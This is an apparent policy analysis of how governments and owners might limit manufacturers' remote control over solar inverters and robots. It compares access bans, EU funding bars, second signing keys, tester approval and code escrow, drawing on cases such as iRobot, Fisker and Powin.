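Cutting off the manufacturer's access delays patches. A manufacturer with direct access can send a patch to every inverter overnight, while an intermediary might need a week or two to test it first. The delay matters less than it would for a device connected directly to the internet, because the gateway keeps most attackers from reaching the unpatched flaw. If the flaw is in the gateway itself, the owner needs a patch from the gateway's maker immediately.

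Cutting off the manufacturer's access also makes faults harder to diagnose. Its engineers can no longer log in, change a setting and see whether the fault disappears. Someone has to do that on site or through the intermediary, which knows the product less well. The manufacturer can still look for patterns in copied data. If it monitors a million inverters, for example, it may notice that a certain capacitor fails after four hot summers and warn owners in advance.

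The warranty may be at risk, since some manufacturers limit it for offline devices. Lithuanian buyers have fairly good bargaining power because every seller of Chinese inverters for large plants there has the same problem. An owner who bought years ago has less, and should get the manufacturer's written agreement before disconnecting anything.

If the manufacturer stops cooperating, the intermediary can keep the plant running, but it cannot supply patches without the signing key.

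### Most roofs are exempt

The 100-kilowatt threshold keeps the law affordable. If separation costs €5,000, it adds €500 per kilowatt to a 10-kilowatt home system, perhaps half the system's price. A household also has no maintenance company to test its updates.

The manufacturer has its most direct access to small systems. At plants above about one megawatt, it normally loses that access once the plant is running, even without a special law. Lithuania's rule therefore probably matters most for systems of 100 kilowatts to one megawatt on the roofs of factories, shops and farms.

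The exempt systems could matter to a country of Lithuania's size. The number of prosumers more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the Lithuanian Energy Ministry puts their permitted output at over 1.8 gigawatts, including businesses with plants above the 100-kilowatt threshold. If two-thirds of that capacity comes from systems below the threshold, and they produce 60% of their capacity at a sunny midday, they supply about 0.7 gigawatts. Chinese manufacturers would control only the part with Chinese inverters.

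Continental Europe's fast reserve of 3 gigawatts could easily cover a loss of 0.7 gigawatts. But the Baltic states are synchronized with that grid through a single line to Poland, and much of the replacement power would have to come over it, so a shutdown of that size could still be a serious problem for Lithuania.

### The EU's bar on funding

In April 2026, the European Commission adopted interim guidance that bars EU-funded clean energy projects from using solar or battery inverters from countries it classifies as high-risk. The ban starts in November 2026 for grid-connected projects and April 2027 for off-grid ones, according to S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026). Including off-grid projects is odd if the aim is to protect the grid, and the United States dropped such inverters from its own restrictions in August.

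Cormac Gilligan, an analyst at S&P Global, expects the bar to affect about 20% of projects, most of them large plants. Manufacturers have less direct access to large plants than to homes, so the bar is poorly targeted. Developers who don't need EU money can still buy Chinese inverters, and plants already built with EU money can keep theirs connected to the manufacturer.

The extra cost seems bearable. Gilligan expects European inverters to cost perhaps 10–20% more. If inverters make up 5% of a project's cost, that adds at most 1% to the total. Supply also looks sufficient, since Europe needs about 60 gigawatts of inverters in 2026 and European factories could provide more than 50 of them. Factories in places such as India, the Middle East and the United States could supply another 100.

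These totals don't show the differences between countries. Jan Krčmář, who heads the Czech Solar Association, accepts the reason for the bar but objects to its speed. European inverter makers have offices and service centres in only some countries. In the others, developers may have to redesign projects and find new suppliers within months. Krčmář would prefer to phase in the bar after an analysis of each country, which would be reasonable for projects already at an advanced stage.

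### From listed countries to listed companies

The Commission's proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act, presented on 20 January 2026, would go beyond funding and let the Commission designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. The EU could then treat suppliers with ties to those countries as high-risk and exclude them from essential infrastructure, including energy.

Under the proposal, the Commission or at least three member states could start an investigation by requesting an EU-wide risk assessment, which would identify the most important digital equipment in a supply chain and the threats to it. Mobile network operators would have at most 36 months to remove a listed supplier's components from key equipment, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). That deadline does not cover solar plants.

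China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, submitted objections on 17 April and called the proposal's idea of "non-technical risk" highly subjective and arbitrary. Assessing non-technical risk does require political judgement, but a purely technical test would miss the risk of a future government order.

In late November, Politico reported that member governments had dropped a plan to designate countries because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. Regulators would instead assess individual companies and could still ban or remove dangerous equipment (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*). A draft two months earlier had already suggested this change for inverters, according to *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026).

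For inverters, the change may matter less than it appears to. Huawei and Sungrow shipped 168 of the roughly 226 gigawatts that Chinese brands sent to Europe between 2015 and 2023, so listing just these two companies would cover about three-quarters of the total. Small brands and white-label products are harder to cover. If a listed company builds and updates inverters sold under an unlisted European brand, a rule based only on brand won't apply to them. Listing companies one at a time also gives a manufacturer time to start selling under another name.

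As of early December 2026, the revision is still a proposal. The governments' version is a negotiating position, and they must still agree on a common text with the European Parliament, where some members may try to restore the country designation. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member, has criticized the governments' decision, arguing that failing to name hostile countries could weaken the EU's influence.

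The funding guidance still classifies inverters by country, so for now the EU's rules for spending its own money are stricter than the law its governments want. The difference is easier to defend than it looks, because refusing a subsidy takes less justification than removing a company's products from the market.

### Purchase, funding and access bans compared

Suppose a distrusted manufacturer can remotely control 10 gigawatts of inverters in a country. Each inverter lasts 12 years, and equal numbers wear out every year. Without restrictions, owners would replace them with the same brand. Plants above the access law's threshold have 40% of the capacity, and a funding bar affects 20% of purchases. The table shows the capacity the manufacturer could still control, assuming everyone obeys the rules and nobody hides a trigger in the firmware.

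| Measure | Devices already installed | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase ban | Stay connected to the manufacturer until they wear out | 7.5 GW | 5.8 GW | 1.7 GW |
| Funding bar | Stay connected, as do most of their replacements | 9.5 GW | 9.2 GW | 8.3 GW |
| Access ban above the threshold | Stay in use, but larger plants cut the connection | 6 GW | 6 GW | 6 GW |
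| Purchase and access bans together | Larger plants cut the connection, and the rest wear out | 4.5 GW | 3.5 GW | 1 GW |

The access ban is most effective in the first few years because it covers devices that are already installed. After almost five years, the purchase ban becomes more effective because the access ban never covers the small systems. The funding bar achieves little by itself, though it might help European manufacturers grow enough to make a later purchase ban cheaper. Compulsory removal, which Britain chose for Huawei's 5G equipment, would work faster than waiting for inverters to wear out but would mean replacing working devices.

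Purchase bans are easier to enforce than access bans. Customs officers and shops can check a model number once, whereas an access ban has to hold at every plant for as long as the inverters last. A technician who plugs a SIM card back in to fix a fault can restore the manufacturer's access in a minute, and the owner may never find out. Lithuania's audits can reduce this problem if they happen regularly and the auditor examines the actual connections instead of a diagram.

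An access ban is cheaper for a country that already has a lot of Chinese equipment and wants to keep building solar plants quickly. But in this example it leaves 6 gigawatts, twice continental Europe's fast reserve, under the manufacturer's control. The country could not remove that control by putting a €5,000 gateway in every house.

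## Who could share control with the vendor, and at what cost?

The owner, a domestic service company, the grid operator or an independent tester could each have a say over updates, and an escrow agent could keep the vendor's code and keys in case the vendor fails. None of these arrangements is enough alone. Requiring a second approval makes a hostile update harder to release, but it also delays urgent patches. Escrow helps only after the vendor fails, when it may be the only way to get another patch. Sharing control can also limit the effects of a vendor's sale, which can put a whole fleet under another country's laws in a day.

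### iRobot's new owner

iRobot, the American company behind the Roomba robot vacuum, filed for bankruptcy on 14 December 2025. It still had 42% of the US robot vacuum market, according to Fortune (2025). On 23 January 2026 Picea, a Chinese company that was already iRobot's main manufacturer and had lent it money, acquired all of its shares. The sale changed nothing inside the Roombas in people's homes, but a Chinese company now owned the business that updates them.

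iRobot (2026) announced a separate US subsidiary, iRobot Safe, to protect American customers' data. It has an independent board of US citizens and an independent Data Security Officer based in the United States. These and other controls are supposed to keep customer data separate from the company's foreign ownership.

The announcement also mentions protecting "connected devices", but its specific measures all concern data. It does not specify who holds the signing keys or whether iRobot Safe can block an update. iRobot's customer page, *Here to stay*, promises to continue "software updates where applicable" and says the company plans no changes to its apps. Engineering stays in Massachusetts, though iRobot's chief executive told TechRadar that the two companies' technical teams would work more closely together.

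A Data Security Officer could stop Picea from copying the floor plans of American homes but still have no power over new firmware. If iRobot Safe held a second signing key and every Roomba accepted only updates signed with both keys, Picea could not update the robots alone, even though it bought iRobot.

The US restrictions on foreign-made robots leave this gap open. They cover future Roombas, as Digital Trends' *The US foreign-made robot crackdown is coming for future Roombas too* (2026) reported, but iRobot can keep updating models that were already authorized.

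### What the owner can refuse

The simplest way to share control is to let the owner postpone or refuse updates. DJI's Romo 2 robot vacuum comes fairly close, because a privacy setting lets it keep working offline, according to *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums* (Wilmot, 2026). A right to refuse is much less useful if the device stops working when the owner refuses an update, as some of Deye's balcony inverters did in Germany.

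From 11 December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require vendors to turn on automatic security updates by default where they suit the product, while giving owners an easy way to opt out and the option to postpone an update. The act's recitals make an exception for industrial settings where an automatic update could interrupt work, which might include warehouses that use robots.

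The act also requires products to protect their programs, commands and configuration against changes "not authorised by the user". Read literally, this would stop a vendor from changing an inverter's grid settings without the owner's consent. Vendors will probably argue that an owner who leaves automatic updates on has authorized all of them.

Vendors will have to handle security flaws for at least five years, or longer if people can be expected to use the product for longer. An inverter that lasts 10 to 15 years should therefore get patches for well over five years. The vendor chooses the period but must tell buyers the month and year it ends. The European Commission can set a minimum for a type of product if the periods vendors choose are too short. Patches must normally be free, and each one must stay available for at least ten years.

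Automatic updates are a sensible default, because many people don't install patches themselves. The WannaCry malware infected more than 200,000 computers in May 2017, two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited.

Professionals miss updates too. While considering a proposal for a central record, Ofgem (2019), Britain's energy regulator, noted that energy suppliers had no easy way to tell whether a smart meter was running the latest firmware.

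If a few cautious owners refuse updates, they can leave a dangerous number of inverters unpatched without stopping a hostile vendor. Suppose 10% of the owners of Huawei's rooftop inverters in Europe turned off updates but stayed online. At midday on a sunny day, all the connected inverters together could be supplying about 31 gigawatts. An attacker who exploited an unpatched flaw could remove about 3 gigawatts, as much as continental Europe's fast reserve. If Huawei itself sent a malicious update, their refusal would protect those 3 gigawatts but leave about 28 exposed.

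Owners who go offline don't create this problem, since attackers can't easily reach their devices over the internet. A right to disconnect without losing power or the warranty is better for the grid than a right to stay online with old firmware.

The case for letting owners refuse updates is stronger for new AI models and features than for security patches. A robot that keeps its old walking model is no easier to hack, and its owner may know that the old model works on the stairs. The Cyber Resilience Act supports this choice by requiring makers to separate security patches from new features where technically possible. But it lets makers of software products patch only the latest version if customers can upgrade for free. If that applied to a robot's software, an owner who declined a new model could miss later security patches.

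### A domestic company with its own key

A domestic company could run the servers that the devices connect to, and the devices could accept only updates signed by both that company and the vendor. The company's signature is essential because a vendor that keeps master access can log in to a server in any country.

Sol-Ark's inverters are a partial example of shared control. Deye builds them, but they run on Sol-Ark's own platform. Sol-Ark may still depend on Deye for new firmware. Lithuania's intermediaries hold the passwords to solar plants, but not a signing key. No inverter or robot fleet is publicly known to require a domestic host's signature on updates.

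The host has to be able to refuse an update. A subsidiary of the vendor, or a small company with one customer, may sign whatever it receives. The host also needs engineers who can test an update, or its signature will only confirm that the file came from the vendor.

### Approval by the customer or a tester

British smart meters come closest to a system in which the manufacturer cannot update a national fleet alone. According to NCSC's *Smart Metering Communications Hub* (2026), the manufacturer writes the firmware, but energy suppliers communicate with the meters, usually through a central communications company called the DCC.

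A panel keeps a Central Products List of approved devices. Rules published by the Smart Energy Code Company allow the DCC, a supplier or a manufacturer to ask the panel to link a firmware image's hash to a listed device model. According to guidance from SECAS (2022), the code's administrator, submissions that include a hash need a digital signature, and a device's status can later change to "removed". Security certificates for smart meters also expire, and the NCSC has a process for reassessing the risks before they do.

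The list works much like a countersignature, as long as suppliers and the DCC send out only listed firmware. But adding firmware to the list can be slow, and security fixes for first-generation meters may be very urgent, so the DCC developed an emergency route for them.

An emergency route is necessary, but a vendor acting on its government's orders could describe a malicious update as an urgent patch. One safeguard would be to limit an emergency update to a small part of the fleet each day while testers examine it. This would leave some devices vulnerable for longer, so the limit would have to rise if attackers were already using the flaw being patched.

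Inverters would be harder to manage this way than meters. Energy suppliers are already responsible for meters, but grid operators have no role in the firmware of home inverters. Grid operators could reasonably judge whether an update changes how an inverter responds to low voltage, but they would have little reason to care about a new screen design. They couldn't judge a robot's walking model either, but a warehouse with 50 robots could test it on two of them first. Operators of large solar plants can already hold back a release, and Ruter is building a similar filter for its buses.

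An independent laboratory could test updates for households, which lack the expertise to do it themselves. No laboratory is known to countersign every release for an inverter or robot fleet. The closest existing practice for those products is certification before sale, which does not block later updates.

### Code and keys in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, the vendor deposits its source code with a third party, which releases it to customers if a specified event occurs, such as the vendor's bankruptcy. For an inverter, the deposit must also include the tools that build the firmware and the server software, as well as the signing key, because the devices would reject any fix not signed with it.

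No inverter or robot maker is publicly known to have deposited its signing keys in this way. Three bankrupt companies left their customers with quite different degrees of control.

Embodied made Moxie, a talking AI robot for children. Before the company closed its servers in January 2025, it released OpenMoxie, a program that owners could run at home instead. The robots needed one last update from Embodied to use it, and those that missed the update would stop working when the servers closed. Embodied also warned in its *OpenMoxie Release* that it would supply no further patches or support. The release was generous, but it depended on Embodied having the time, staff and goodwill to prepare it.

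The carmaker Fisker filed for bankruptcy in June 2024, leaving about 11,000 electric cars in use. American Lease, which was buying more than 3,000 unsold Fisker cars, learned that Fisker could not transfer the cars' data to a server Fisker didn't own, as InsideEVs reported. American Lease then agreed to pay another $2.5 million over five years for access, according to The Drive's *Fisker Buyer Will Pay for Critical EV Service Data, Saving Bankruptcy Deal*.

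American Lease also agreed to extend the service to private owners, but nobody signed a contract. Electrek's *Fisker went bankrupt and owners built open source car company* reports that the deal collapsed after American Lease asked the owners' association to pay 58% of the running costs and refused to provide itemized invoices. The owners lost their remote connections, and a pending software recall could not go ahead. The source code had survived the bankruptcy, but the owners had no enforceable right to it.

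Powin's customers did better. The American company combined Chinese battery cells with inverters and its own control software, and had installed 11.3 gigawatt-hours of grid batteries by the time it went bankrupt in June 2025. Spector's *Powin fueled the US grid storage boom. Then the company crashed* quotes a former customer as saying that everyone was trying to avoid "bricked systems". FlexGen, another American company, bought all of Powin's intellectual property and its spare parts, and hired some of its former employees. FlexGen planned to connect Powin's projects to its own operations centre, according to Energy-Storage.news' *US bankruptcy court approves FlexGen acquisition of Powin assets, including all IP*.

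The batteries therefore got a new maintainer that had the code and some of the people who understood it. FlexGen now supports more than 25 gigawatt-hours at over 200 sites in ten countries (pv magazine USA, 2025), so one break-in could affect more batteries than before.

Under US bankruptcy law, if a bankrupt company rejects a software licence, the customer can treat the licence as terminated or keep using the software (Bloomberg Government, *Counsel Should Draft IP Agreements With Bankruptcy in Mind*). This could help a utility that had negotiated access to the source code. A household normally has no such licence. Even with one, the right to use the code doesn't oblige anyone to write patches.

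The Cyber Resilience Act does not require escrow. It does require a vendor that is closing to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. The recitals suggest that vendors consider releasing their source code when support ends, either publicly or to a company that promises to continue support, but do not mention signing keys.

### The arrangements compared

The table assumes that devices technically enforce any second approval. It also assumes that a domestic host controls remote commands as well as updates, while the other approvers control updates only.

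| Arrangement | Urgent security flaw | Pressure from vendor's government | Commercial dispute | Bankruptcy or sale | Harmful model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor alone | Fastest patch | No barrier | Vendor can lock devices | Buyer gains control, or updates end | Vendor decides whether to go back |
| Owner can refuse | Some devices stay unpatched | Protects only the few who refuse | Owner can refuse a new lock | Owner can keep the old version, without patches | Owner can keep the old model if it runs on the robot |
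| Domestic host with a second key | Fast if both companies cooperate | Stops commands, may miss hidden code | Stops a lock, but vendor can withhold patches | Buyer can't act alone; patches end if vendor closes | Host can hold it back |
| Grid operator or fleet customer approves | Some delay | May miss hidden code; commands still work | Can refuse a new lock | Same as for a domestic host | Fleet customer can try it on a few robots |
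| Independent tester countersigns | Delay, unless there is an emergency route | More likely to find hidden code; commands still work | Can refuse a new lock | Same as for a domestic host | Catches common faults, misses rare ones |
| Escrow | No effect | No effect | Helps only if the contract covers disputes | A successor can write patches, but a sale may not trigger release | No effect |

The domestic host has the clearest advantage when the vendor's government puts pressure on the vendor. Because the host runs the connection, it can block an ordinary "off" command from the vendor, which a laboratory cannot do however long it examines the firmware. Hidden code remains a problem for every approver, so a host with its own testers or the support of an independent laboratory would be better than a host alone.

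A vendor's sale and its closure may call for different arrangements. A second keyholder would have limited Picea's power over Roombas after the sale, but could not have written patches if iRobot had shut down. Ordinary escrow, which releases the code only when support ends, could help after a closure but would not have applied to the sale, because iRobot went on supporting its products. The escrow contract would need to treat a change of owner as a separate event, perhaps by transferring the signing key to the domestic host before the sale.

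In a commercial dispute, a second approver can stop a lock like Deye's only if the lock arrives as a new update. The approver can't remove a lock that is already in the firmware or force the vendor to supply patches. An escrow agreement could release the code if the vendor withheld a security patch for, say, 30 days, but the vendor might go to court over whether the delay was justified.

After a harmful model update, the host can protect the robots that haven't installed it yet, but it may not be able to restore the others, because going back to an old version normally requires the vendor's signature. With each release, the vendor could also sign permission to return to the previous model and let the host decide whether to use it. If the model runs in a data centre, none of these approvals helps unless the approver also controls the data centre.

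Combining a domestic host with escrow would therefore cover the most events, because the host could use the deposited code if the vendor failed. This combination would also be one of the most expensive choices, and the host would be an attractive target.

### Does the vendor's country matter after a break-in?

Sadot, whose company sells cybersecurity for renewable energy, argues that an inverter's country of origin becomes "functionally irrelevant" once an intruder has access. In Denmark in 2023, attackers got in through network gateways from Zyxel, which Sadot describes as a Western-aligned vendor. Many Western inverters have also contained Chinese-made modems and processors.

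Unlike an intruder, who has to break in first, a vendor already has access to its inverters, and a government may be able to order the vendor to use that access. An inverter's origin affects how likely such an order is, even though Sadot is right that a German inverter under an intruder's control is as dangerous as a Chinese one.

The objection is a good reason to require a second approval for updates to large fleets, whether or not the vendor's country is trusted. An intruder who stole a European vendor's key would then also need the approver's key. The approver would still have to be outside the reach of the vendor's government.

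### Who pays, and who is liable for a delay?

Testing costs roughly the same for a small fleet as for a large one. If a laboratory charged €100,000 to examine a release, a vendor with a million inverters would pay 10 cents per inverter, and a vendor with 5,000 would pay €20. Four releases a year for ten years would cost the small vendor €800 per inverter. A rule that applied to every vendor could therefore drive out small European makers and leave more of the market to Huawei and Sungrow. Requiring a second approval only above a certain fleet size would avoid this and still cover the vendors that could endanger the grid.

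Owners have little reason to pay for protecting the grid, because most of the benefit goes to other people. For inverters, a small charge on electricity bills would be fairer. Owners of warehouse robots benefit directly and can reasonably pay. Large customers can also negotiate better terms. According to Law360, the judge in Powin's case approved $54 million of asset sales only after the company had spent most of a day negotiating over customers' objections. Fisker car owners, by contrast, had to rely on an unsigned agreement.

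Delays in approving updates raise a harder legal problem. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to fix flaws and distribute patches "without delay", but a manufacturer that needed someone else's signature could not do this alone. Under the new EU product liability rules, a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update, but only if it controlled the update. If a tester delayed a robot's patch and the robot then injured someone, the manufacturer could blame the tester, and the injured person might have to prove negligence under national law. The liability rules also don't cover businesses' losses from a blackout.

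Approvers will probably be too slow if people blame them for approving a bad update but not for holding up a good one. A law could give them a fixed period, such as three days for a security patch, and make them liable for harm caused by a longer delay without good reason. They would then need insurance, which would add to the price of every update.
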